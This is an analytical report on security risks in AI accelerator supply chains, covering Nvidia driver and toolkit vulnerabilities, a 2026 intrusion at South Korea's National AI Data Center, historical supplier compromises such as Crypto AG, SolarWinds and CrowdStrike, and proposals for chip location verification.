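Laboratory tests can't measure how likely a real attack is, because the researchers start with the access they need and have time to prepare. The GPUThor team spent four days preparing its attack on a card it owned, with no operator trying to stop it. An operator who monitored memory errors, as Nvidia now recommends, might have noticed. However, the card's count of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and errors that ECC misses raise no alarm.

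## Vulnerabilities and break-ins in deployed accelerator systems

Nvidia regularly publishes bulletins about flaws in the software it ships with its accelerators. The bulletin dated 30 September 2026 was unusually long, listing 98 vulnerabilities in the display driver, which also runs data-centre accelerators. Nvidia rated 63 of them high and 35 medium, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). Flaws in Nvidia's vGPU software, which divides a GPU among several virtual machines, brought the total to 114. At least one of the vGPU flaws was rated critical, the highest category.

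Some of the driver flaws were in firmware and others were in kernel-mode code, which runs with the operating system's privileges. Depending on the flaw, an attacker might run code, gain extra privileges, crash the machine, or read or alter data. These flaws were in software that Nvidia's customers install everywhere, while the laboratory memory faults affected particular cards.

### Why the count rose

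Earlier driver bulletins in 2026 were much shorter. January's covered five high-severity flaws in the driver, the vGPU software and an audio driver, according to Rankiteo's *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Vulnerability Enables Code Execution and Privilege Escalation*. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counted 14 flaws for May, and Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) counted 15. The worst of them scored 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's severity scale.

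Nvidia rated most of the May flaws high-severity, while Cybersecurity Help rated all 15 low, perhaps because an attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. That requirement is much easier to meet in a shared cloud than in a closed training cluster.

Nvidia listed seven times as many driver vulnerabilities in September as in May, more likely because of increased searching than because the driver got that much worse. Other companies' lists were also long in September. Security NEXT reported 673 security fixes in Oracle's monthly update and 108 in version 154 of Google's Chrome browser. Chrome 142, released in October 2025, had 20.

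AI now does much of this searching. In August 2025, automated systems in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws. Nvidia has published the source code of its Linux kernel driver since 2022, which makes the driver easier for outsiders and their AI tools to search. It isn't clear how many of the 98 flaws AI found, and the bulletin may be long partly because it covers several months of reports. But Nvidia rated nearly two-thirds of the flaws high severity, so the extra searching didn't turn up only trivial ones.

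How often separate searchers find the same flaws is a better guide to the quality of the code. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws in a driver and a second team finds 50, including 30 that the first team also found. The first team found 60% of the second team's flaws, so it seems to have found about 60% of all the flaws, which implies a total of about 100. If the teams had only three flaws in common, the estimate would be about 1,000. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. The estimate is too low if some flaws are easier to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones. Vendors rarely publish how many duplicate reports they receive, so outsiders usually can't do this calculation.

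Comparing Nvidia's count of published vulnerabilities with AMD's wouldn't show whose code is better either. AMD publishes its own bulletins, but its Linux driver is part of the Linux kernel. Since 2024, the kernel's maintainers have assigned a CVE number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, so many of AMD's driver flaws are listed under a much lower threshold than Nvidia's. Google and Amazon run most of their own accelerators in their own data centres, where they can fix a flaw without asking customers to install anything. They have less need to publish bulletins, so a short public list for TPUs or Trainium is weak evidence of how many flaws their software has.

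### The Container Toolkit and its incomplete fix

The Nvidia Container Toolkit lets a container use the accelerators of its host machine. In September 2024 the cloud security company Wiz reported that a malicious container could use a flaw in the toolkit to reach the host's files and take over the machine. Nvidia rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity and released a corrected version that month. Wiz estimated that roughly a third of cloud environments had a vulnerable version.

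Wiz found a way around the fix, and Nvidia released a second one in February 2025. A company that had installed the first fix on the day it came out was therefore exposed for another four and a half months, probably without knowing it. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed another flaw in the toolkit, which it called NVIDIAScape. Like the earlier flaw, it allowed an escape from the container and scored 9.0. Wiz estimated that it affected 37% of cloud environments. Nvidia had released a corrected version before the disclosure.

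These percentages count customers' cloud environments, so a company with one test server counts as much as one with thousands of accelerators. They cover only the environments Wiz scans, and Wiz sells protection against this kind of flaw. The risk also varies within the 37%. A company that runs only its own containers is at risk mainly if it installs a tampered-with container, whereas a cloud company that runs several customers' containers on one machine has to assume that a customer might be hostile.

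The toolkit works only with Nvidia's chips, so a company that also had AMD accelerators could have moved its work to them while waiting for a fix. The company would still have been exposed after the incomplete fix, because in October 2024 it would have had no reason to move its work.

### Software for watching and managing the fleet

Operators of large clusters rely on software to see which accelerators are busy, hot or faulty. Nvidia's DCGM Exporter collects this data from the chips and sends it to the operator's monitoring system. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Lava found a flaw that let outsiders crash the exporter without logging in. Nvidia rated the flaw 8.2 and published a bulletin on 28 July 2026.

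In four scans between March and May, Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed the exporter to the internet. They belonged to nearly 300 organisations and reported more than 12,000 GPUs, including H100s, H200s and B300s. None required a password, so anyone could see what hardware a server had and how heavily its owner used it. About a quarter of the servers also exposed the debugging feature that made the crash possible.

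Lava's researchers first assumed that the operators had set up the software incorrectly, but then they reproduced the problem with Nvidia's unmodified official version. Nvidia had shipped the debugging feature, and the operators had put the service where strangers could reach it. The Air Force workshop on monoculture had treated configuration mistakes and developers' mistakes as separate types of attack, but here an attacker needed both. Voltage Park, a GPU cloud company, confirmed that its customers had set up all 71 of the exposed exporters on its servers, and it contacted those customers.

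The 12,000 GPUs are only about a thousandth of what Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, even allowing for the difference between counting chips and counting H100-equivalents. The flaw wouldn't have let anyone steal a model, but an operator whose monitoring has crashed might miss other problems, including the memory errors Nvidia now advises customers to watch for.

Nvidia's other management products had more serious flaws. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Nvidia disclosed 14 flaws in its Infrastructure Controller, which automates the setup and maintenance of whole servers, and fixed them in version 2.0. The worst, rated 9.8, was a login credential written into the program. *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark* (Son, 2026) reports that Nvidia had fixed a similar mistake a month earlier, a cryptographic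 key built into the software that manages its InfiniBand networks. A built-in secret is an extreme case of monoculture, because every customer who installs that version has the same one. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) warned that month of flaws in the Triton Inference Server, which companies use to serve finished models.

In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's management-controller firmware. Anyone who could reach the controller over a network could skip the login and control the server, change its firmware or damage it permanently. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium confirmed it in servers from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack. The HPE server was the Cray XD670, an AI training machine that holds eight Nvidia accelerators. Avoiding Nvidia's management software would not have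 protected an operator from this flaw.

AMI released a fix that month, but customers had to wait for their server maker to build it into its own firmware. In June 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, the first management-controller flaw to be listed there. CISA didn't name any victims, so it is unclear whether they included operators of AI clusters.

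### The break-in at South Korea's National AI Data Center

The National AI Data Center in Gwangju opened in October 2023 and runs AI programs for about 200 institutions and commercial customers. NHN Cloud, which operates it, added Nvidia B300 accelerators in August 2026, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center via Nvidia GPU Driver* (Faisal, 2026). On 6 December NHN Cloud announced that an intruder had got in through a flaw in an Nvidia driver.

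The first known attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. The intruder used the driver flaw to enter a container, according to 이's *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중* (2026). NHN Cloud did not discover the intrusion until 5 December (Spider's Web, *Wielki włam hakerów do państwowego centrum. Tak się kończy brak aktualizacji sterowników*, 2026). Investigators found malicious code on some hypervisors, and some customers' virtual servers on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses.

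Reports differ on how this affected those customers. Faisal writes that, according to NHN Cloud, the content of the services on their servers had been exposed. *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, describes that content only as at risk of exposure. NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal data, but the intruder could still have copied models or training data, which often contain no personal data.

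NHN Cloud blocked two outside addresses, cut off the machines the intruder had used as relays, and revoked credentials that might have leaked. It also shut down the API of a management tool the intruder had compromised. It reported the break-in to the Korea Internet & Security Agency, began notifying affected customers individually, and opened a channel for compensation claims.

NHN Cloud hasn't identified the flaw, the driver version or the intruder, and it hasn't said how many customers the break-in affected. The headline of the Spider's Web article blames a failure to update drivers, but the article itself treats the old driver as an unconfirmed rumor. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) notes that NHN Cloud applied security patches afterwards without saying which ones. If they included a new Nvidia driver, a fix existed by early December, but Nvidia could have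 released it before or after the break-in. The flaw might be one of the 98 from September, an older one, or one that Nvidia didn't know about. Faster updates would have helped only in the first two cases.

The route from the container to the hypervisors is also unknown. 东方财富网 treats the case as proof that a driver flaw can break the isolation between customers. KBY Technologies considers a route through the driver plausible, because the driver has high privileges on the host, but notes that nobody has confirmed it. The compromised management tool and the revoked credentials suggest that the driver flaw may have been only the first step. NHN Cloud did not connect the break-in to the Container Toolkit.

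The Gwangju centre runs Korean-made chips alongside Nvidia H100s, according to Asia Business Daily's *From GPU Acquisition to Operations... Platform for Enhanced Efficiency*. 钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞* reports that NHN Cloud buys most of its AI chips from Nvidia, but also buys from Intel and from British and Korean companies. But a second brand of accelerator gives customers little protection from an intruder who already controls the hypervisor their servers run on. NHN Cloud also has 7,656 Nvidia B200s at a site in Seoul, and the reports mention no intrusion there. That fits a break-in at one site better than a flaw that exposed everything at once, though the investigation had barely started.

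On 8 December, 新浪网's *英伟达GPU，被曝存在安全漏洞* (2026) was still relaying the company's own account. Other operators that use Nvidia's chips may have the same flaw, but they can't check their machines or act on it until NHN Cloud or Nvidia names it.

### One fix, many installations

With one dominant vendor, one set of fixes can protect a large part of the world's accelerators. The May 2026 bulletin covered products from GeForce gaming cards to Tesla data-centre accelerators, five driver branches and six virtualisation platforms, according to the UAE Cyber Security Council. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* shows that the worst flaw alone affected the Linux driver, the vGPU software and Nvidia's cloud gaming software. Nvidia's engineers fixed it in all three at once, and security agencies could give everyone the same advice. If the same customers had used five vendors,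 each vendor would have had to find and fix its own flaws, and some would have been slower than Nvidia.

But Nvidia can't install the fix. In its advice on the May bulletin, OSG warned the research centres in its network that they might have to restart GPU programs or reboot machines, and told them to begin with shared systems. A cloud company can often update a few machines at a time, but this is harder during a large training run because the accelerators work in step.

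Pausing 100,000 accelerators for an hour costs $300,000 at an assumed $3 per accelerator-hour, and little work is lost if the operator saves the model first. The greater worry may be that the new driver slows the run down or introduces a fault, so a careful operator tests it first. Spider's Web attributed the Gwangju break-in to laziness, but some delay in updating is needed for testing.

Some customers aren't sure they need the update. In a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a supplier asked whether it had to patch servers at a financial company whose network has no outside connection. The supplier had no Nvidia support contract, and Dell, which made the servers, had told it to ask Nvidia. The question was reasonable, since an attacker would need existing access to the machine. But a fix can stall between companies in this way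 even after Nvidia has released it.

Public data on delays is scarce and mostly covers the steps before installation. Dell published its advisory two days after Nvidia's January 2026 bulletin, according to a German government record in the GCVE (2026) database. Dassault Systèmes, which makes engineering software, has to approve new drivers for its customers' workstations. It took two weeks to certify the January fix (Dassault Systèmes, *January 2026*, 2026) and more than a month to list the July 2025 fix as compatible (Dassault Systèmes, *July 2025 NVIDIA Software Driver Fix Security Vulnerabilities*, 2025).

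| Fix | Next step | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia driver, January 2026 | Dell issues its own advisory | 2 days |
| Nvidia driver, January 2026 | Dassault Systèmes certifies workstations | 14 days |
| Nvidia driver, July 2025 | Dassault Systèmes lists the driver as compatible | More than a month |
| AMI controller firmware, March 2025 | Asus releases firmware for its products | About six weeks |

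None of these dates shows when an AI data centre installed a fix, but delays of this length add up. If Nvidia issues four driver bulletins a year and an operator installs each fix after 30 days, its machines run with publicly known flaws for about 120 days, a third of the year. Installing each fix within a week would cut that to at most 28 days. The number of flaws in a bulletin doesn't change this figure, but a bulletin with 98 flaws gives an attacker more to choose from than one with five.

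The effect of AI on security depends partly on patching speed. When a defender's AI finds a flaw first, Nvidia can fix it before anybody exploits it. But attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and AI helps them too, as Spider's Web notes. A longer list of published flaws therefore helps operators that update within days but may harm those that take months.

### Have several frontier developers been hit at once?

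Several times a year, Nvidia discloses flaws that many sites share, and a single flaw can affect everything from gaming cards to training clusters. Attacks that use these flaws are much harder to find in the public record. When Nvidia fixed a batch of driver flaws in autumn 2025, heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* reported no known attacks, and Son found no confirmed attacks using the August 2026 flaws. The AMI flaw and the Gwangju break-in are exceptions.

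There is no public report of an attacker breaking into several frontier developers at once through a shared accelerator flaw. The Gwangju intrusion comes closest because it affected several customers, but they shared an operator as well as a chip vendor, and none of the reports names a frontier developer among them.

This absence is only mildly reassuring. Large clusters for training language models have existed for about four years. If such attacks happened once every two years on average and always became public, there would still be a 14% chance of seeing none in that time. Some might also stay secret, because a developer whose weights have been copied still has them and may never notice the theft. NHN Cloud took nearly a week to discover an intruder who had installed malicious code on its hypervisors, and a spy who wanted one file would have reason to leave far fewer traces.

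## Case histories of compromised suppliers and shared components

The intruder in Gwangju broke into one operator's machines, but someone who compromises a supplier can reach many operators at once, through products and updates that they install themselves. No public report describes such an attack on AI accelerators, but it has happened to other suppliers, and the closest case involves Nvidia itself.

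### The 2022 theft from Nvidia

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia's internal systems. According to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022), Nvidia confirmed the loss of "employee passwords and some Nvidia proprietary information". The group claimed to have a terabyte of data, including source code for GPU drivers, but Nvidia didn't confirm the amount. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* put the leaked amount at about 20 gigabytes.

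The group wanted Nvidia to remove the limits on cryptocurrency mining from its RTX 30 gaming cards, according to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*. Krebs on Security describes the group's leader as a teenager who cared less about ransoms than about stealing and leaking source code. In 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's attacks, including the one on Nvidia.

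The leak included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. Such a certificate lets Windows check which company a program comes from and whether anyone has altered it. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* reported that researchers found malware with Nvidia's signature within days. Some of it was designed to steal passwords or control computers remotely.

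The shared element was Windows' trust in Nvidia's signature. Windows checks signatures the same way on a PC with an AMD graphics card, so buying another brand of chip gave no protection. There is no public count of the computers attacked. A signature gets malware past only one check, so the attacker still needed some other way in.

Recovery was awkward because Nvidia had signed genuine drivers with the same certificates. If Microsoft had made Windows reject those certificates outright, some older Nvidia cards would have stopped working properly. A Microsoft security executive instead pointed administrators to a Windows feature that restricts which drivers a computer loads. Withdrawing trust from a vendor's old key disrupts more customers when the vendor's products are widely used.

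Nothing published since suggests that the group obtained the keys Nvidia uses to sign accelerator firmware. Losing those keys would have been far more serious, because an administrator can't change which keys a chip accepts as easily as which drivers Windows accepts. The stolen source code might have helped someone find flaws in the driver, though that advantage shrank in May 2022, when Nvidia published the source of its Linux kernel driver.

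Lapsus$ claimed to have been inside Nvidia's systems for about a week. The public learned of the theft quickly because the group boasted about it. A spy agency would have kept the same theft secret, and Nvidia might have continued to trust the stolen keys.

### Crypto AG, a front for two intelligence services

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly became its joint owners and had its machines weakened so they could read customers' messages. More than 120 countries bought the machines, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020), though the Soviet Union and China never did. A Washington Post investigation republished by the Daily Herald names Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican among the customers.

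Here the shared element was the vendor. Checking that a machine was genuine would not have revealed the weakness, because the weakness was in the genuine product. Attestation has the same limit, because it identifies an accelerator's firmware without showing that the firmware is trustworthy.

No one can say how many customers came to harm, but some consequences are known. The two services passed Argentina's messages to Britain during the Falklands War, and in 1986 they read Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin nightclub. Iran imprisoned one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, for almost a year on suspicion of espionage. He was innocent, and like most of the staff he didn't know who owned the company.

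Bühler's arrest in 1992 led to public suspicion, and the Swiss federal police investigated in 1994 and 1995 but could not establish who owned the company. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services owned it, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence. The service kept this from the country's political leaders and used the knowledge to read other countries' messages. Germany sold its share to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA dissolved the company in 2018. According to Swissinfo, the ministers in office in 2019 learned of the affair only that autumn, a few months before journalists made it public, half a century after it began.

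The journalists relied on a classified CIA history. The committee obtained a copy and considered it authentic, but found many of its details about Switzerland vague and some wrong.

Customers could replace their machines, but they could not restore the secrecy of the decades of messages the two services had already read. A developer whose weights have been copied is in the same position, since replacing its accelerators won't retrieve the copy.

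Crypto AG sold different products to different customers. The committee believes that Swiss authorities never received the weak machines, and it thought the authorities' ability to test what they bought, and even influence the design, was important. It considered this possible only with suppliers that develop and manufacture in Switzerland, and concluded that the government shouldn't buy encryption from foreign suppliers. Hardly any country could follow that advice when buying accelerators.

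A vendor that sells different versions to different customers can also mislead people who rely on someone else's inspection. If an American developer examined its own accelerators and found nothing wrong, a buyer in another country would learn little about the ones it had received. Uniform firmware helps because two customers can compare their copies and notice any difference, but circuits are harder to compare. The Crypto AG case explains why some governments suspect hidden access in foreign chips, but it isn't evidence that any accelerator has it.

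### The Infineon flaw

Infineon, a German chip maker, supplied security chips with a software library that generated weak cryptographic keys. Anyone who had a key's public half, which owners are meant to share, might be able to calculate the private half and impersonate the owner or forge signatures. Nemec, Sys and colleagues found the flaw in January 2017 and, in *ROCA* (2017), traced it to certified products from 2012 or earlier. It had therefore gone unnoticed for about five years, and neither of the two main certification schemes for such products had caught it.

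At least a billion chips had the flaw, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). They were in identity documents in Estonia and at least ten other countries, including Slovakia and Brazil, and in computers from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu. A company that bought computers from two of those brands to reduce its risk could therefore have had the same flaw in both. Some of the chips helped computers check their software at startup, much as an accelerator's root of trust does.

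The researchers told Infineon on 1 February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before telling the public. Estonia, where more than half the population had an affected card, found out only at the end of August (ERR News, *Potential security risk could affect 750,000 Estonian ID cards*, 2017), when the researchers warned it. The Estonian authority later concluded that both the vendor and the international warning system had failed it. Operators of servers with AMI's controller firmware also had to wait for companies further up the supply chain, but they knew that a flaw existed.

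On 3 November Estonia suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. People could renew them from a home computer, and about 330,000 cards had been updated a month later, according to the authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). By the end of March the total was 494,000, or 95% of the cards that people used online. The government then revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 others. It knew of no abuse of the flaw, according to *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). Spain also disabled the certificates on its affected cards, according to INCIBE's *Electronic DNIs disabled due to failures in their digital signature* (2017).

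Estonia recovered quickly in part because it had built a way to update cards remotely. It was also lucky that the cards' firmware contained several cryptographic libraries, only one of which had the flaw. Building this kind of diversity into a single product costs much less than adding a second vendor.

A comparable flaw in accelerators would be a weakness in how a vendor generates their identity keys, though none is known. Nvidia burns a permanent key into each chip, so it couldn't issue better keys as Estonia did. The accelerators would still train models as well as before, but anyone relying on their attestation could no longer be sure which chip had signed it. A second identity key, generated by a different method and left unused until needed, would be a cheap precaution if the design has room for it.

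### A tampered update and a faulty one

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. Between March and June 2020, the company released Orion updates that contained a backdoor. The updates had SolarWinds' valid signature because intruders had altered the software before the company signed it. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

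Up to 18,000 customers installed a tampered update to SolarWinds' Orion software, but the intruders went on to hack well under 1% of them. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the victims, while SolarWinds later put the number hacked through Orion at fewer than 100. The counts may differ because the intruders also used other routes.

The tampering went unnoticed for nine months, until the security company FireEye discovered it in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools. SolarWinds later found that the intruders had first entered its network in 2019. CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion as soon as the news came out. Most customers had little left to do after disconnecting it, but the organisations the intruders had singled out spent months searching their networks, because removing Orion didn't remove intruders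 who had already moved to other systems.

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was an accident. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs with high privileges on its customers' computers and updates itself several times a day. One of these updates contained a mistake that crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers went down, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike's customers on Macs and Linux were unaffected, which is the kind of protection that Geer and colleagues had hoped to get from diversity.

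CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the computers that had already crashed still had to be repaired one at a time, often by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and its chief executive said staff had to reset 40,000 servers. Nearly all the affected computers were working again within ten days.

The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of it. That implies insured losses of at least $540 million, compared with an early estimate of $90 million for SolarWinds. The comparison understates the harm from SolarWinds, because no policy pays for a government's stolen secrets. But it shows that a vendor with access to millions of machines can cause billions of dollars in losses by accident.

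Some customers ran an older version of CrowdStrike's program so that others would discover any problems first. This didn't protect them from the faulty update, because it was a data file that their version setting didn't cover. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files in stages and letting customers choose when to install them. Nvidia's drivers and firmware don't normally install themselves on training clusters, so an operator can try a new version on a few machines first. A two-day trial on 1% of a cluster would probably catch a fault like CrowdStrike's, but it would almost certainly miss an update like SolarWinds', which worked normally for months.

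### The disputed report about Supermicro

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server boards made for Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. If the report is true, the attack would be the best precedent for tampering with AI hardware, since Supermicro also builds servers for Nvidia's accelerators.

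Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report of malicious hardware in Supermicro products in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies, and investigators hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its story, which it based on 17 anonymous sources. It published a longer one in 2021, which Supermicro also disputed.

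Nobody has ever shown the public an altered board. Intelligence agencies might have kept one secret, but a board is a physical object, and engineers at many companies would have had the chance to photograph it. After eight years the lack of a specimen counts heavily against the story. It can't be used as evidence of how often such tampering happens or how much damage it does. (The current American investigation of Supermicro is about something else, the suspected smuggling of accelerators to China, according to AsiaOne's *How the Trump administration determined Jensen Huang is not a national security threat* (2026).)

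### People inside the vendor

Some employees of a chip vendor can change a design, approve firmware for signing or read about unfixed flaws. If a foreign intelligence service recruited or blackmailed one of them, it might gain something it could use against every customer, and the customers could not vet that person themselves. Good controls at the vendor therefore don't depend on the loyalty of any one employee, however senior.

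On 8 November 2026 Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The board had no reason to believe that the effort had compromised Nvidia's secrets or national security. Huang supported the investigation, promised to cooperate and assured staff of his loyalty to America, while China called the spying allegations "baseless vilification and smearing", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Investigation Into Reports CEO Jensen Huang Was Target* (2026).

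Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his personal conduct, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia announced that the board was confident, based on input from senior American officials, that his return posed no national security risk. AsiaOne reports that the Justice Department had not formally investigated him. The department relied on its investigations of two Nvidia customers, which had found no evidence that he had broken the law. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the board and Congress are still investigating.

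Being a target is not evidence of wrongdoing, and none of these accounts suggests that anyone tampered with Nvidia's chips, firmware or signing keys. Nvidia has since set up a board committee on national security and export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer. For customers, the number of people who must approve new firmware before Nvidia signs it matters at least as much.

### How far the cases apply to training clusters

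| Case | Shared element | Exposed | Known to be harmed | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2022 | Windows' trust in Nvidia's signature | Windows computers | Not counted | About a week, according to the thieves |
| Crypto AG | The vendor | Governments of more than 120 countries | Not counted | Suspected after 22 years, confirmed after 50 |
| Infineon | Key-generation library | At least 1 billion chips | None known in Estonia | About 5 years |
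| SolarWinds | Signed update | Up to 18,000 customers | About 100 organisations | 9 months |
| CrowdStrike | Automatic update | 8.5 million computers | 8.5 million computers | Minutes |

The number of systems exposed is a poor guide to the harm. The Infineon flaw affected by far the most devices, but the only harm may have been the cost of replacing keys. Operators notice at once when a failure stops their machines, whereas a failure that leaks secrets can go unnoticed for years. AI developers should therefore expect to learn about a driver that crashes long before they learn about one that secretly leaks data.

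These cases can't show how likely a compromise is. They are famous because they were large or strange, and nobody has a list of the suppliers that spies tried and failed to infiltrate, or infiltrated without being caught.

Training clusters are mostly easier to protect and repair than office computers. There are far fewer of them, and each has professional staff who could repair crashed machines faster than an airline with computers at every airport. Blocking all outgoing connections is also much more practical in a cluster that only trains models than in an office, where people need the web. In 2021 CISA told a US senator that a firewall with this rule would have neutralised the tampered SolarWinds software.

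Isolation doesn't keep out a bad update, however, because the operator installs it. In the earlier example, an attacker could reach just under 2% of the world's AI computing power because they could run programs on only 5% of the machines with the flawed driver. If the driver itself contained the attacker's code, they could reach all of those machines, which hold 39% of that computing power. The attacker would still need a way to get data out, so the restrictions on outgoing traffic would matter even more.

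When a supplier is compromised, AI developers face more risk than its typical customer because they are more valuable targets. SolarWinds' customers had less than a 1% chance of exploitation on average, but the intruders chose their victims selectively. Suppose a spy agency has a way into 10,000 organisations and enough staff to follow up on 100. A typical company on the list can feel fairly safe, but a frontier developer would probably be among the 100 because its expensive model fits on a few disks.

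## Governance features in practice: what one dominant vendor makes easier

A vendor that updates most of the world's accelerators is a danger if compromised, but it can also add a feature to most of them with a single release. Governments want features that would let them locate exported chips and perhaps see what the owners do with them. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers keep getting around the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's 2026 interview with the researcher Jacob Feldgoise, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 such chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number could be quite different, because researchers have to extrapolate from only a little over ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered.

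### Types of hardware-enabled mechanism

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that AI chips already contain much of the technology needed for governance features, such as secure boot and attestation. Engineers would still have to strengthen it against owners who want to defeat it.

In a 2024 study, the American research organisation RAND examined two ways to restrict exported chips. Under "offline licensing", an accelerator periodically needs a new licence to keep working. Under the "fixed set" proposal, each accelerator can exchange data at high speed only with a particular group of others, so a buyer can't combine thousands of chips sold for small jobs into a training cluster.

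The 2025 work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees is more ambitious. It proposes putting a secure processor next to the accelerator, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would monitor the accelerator's work and enforce rules that the parties to an agreement could change later. For example, two countries might agree to cap the size of training runs, then lower the cap after a few years without replacing any chips.

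| Purpose | How it works | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Report identity | The chip signs a statement with its permanent key | On sale in recent Nvidia accelerators |
| Verify location | Trusted servers time the chip's signed replies | Prototypes on H100s |
| Record use | The chip keeps a signed log of the work it does | Research designs |
| Limit use | The chip refuses certain work or connections | Research designs for AI, though Nvidia has limited cryptocurrency mining |
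| Require a licence | The chip stops or slows down without a valid licence | Research designs for AI, though Intel has sold processor features that customers unlock with a licence |

Nvidia's attempt to restrict cryptocurrency mining shows that limits on how chips are used can fail. In 2021 it began selling RTX 30 gaming cards that mined cryptocurrency at reduced speed. Within weeks it accidentally removed the limit from one model by releasing a test driver, and by mid-2022 miners had found ways around the rest. A government that wanted to train a frontier model would have far more money to spend on bypassing such limits than the miners did.

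Reporting a chip's identity or location is less technically demanding than licensing its use, and it places a smaller burden on the customer. If the check fails, the accelerator still works, whereas a faulty licence system could stop a training run. This is one reason location checks have made the most progress among lawmakers.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends a signal to a chip and gets an answer one millisecond later, the signal can have travelled at most 200 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 100 kilometres:

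maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) describes how officials could use response times to check where chips are. They would put trusted "landmark servers" at known places, and each server would measure how long nearby accelerators take to reply. Each chip signs its reply with its own key so that another computer closer to the server can't simply answer for it.

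Suppose a server in Singapore is used to check whether an accelerator is also there. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A reply after five milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres, which rules out China. But a chip in Johor, across the strait in Malaysia, could reply just as quickly.

Real signals take longer than the formula implies, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided its key is still secret, while a slow one might mean that the chip was smuggled or that the network was busy.

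Estimates of the accuracy of location verification vary. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts it at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the main American bill, gives about 50 miles in *The Chip Security Act*. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters in 2025 that he expected only a country-level location. The 20-mile figure looks hard to achieve, because light covers 20 miles of fibre and back in about a third of a millisecond, and any extra delay widens the area where the chip could be. However, knowing the country is usually enough for export controls.

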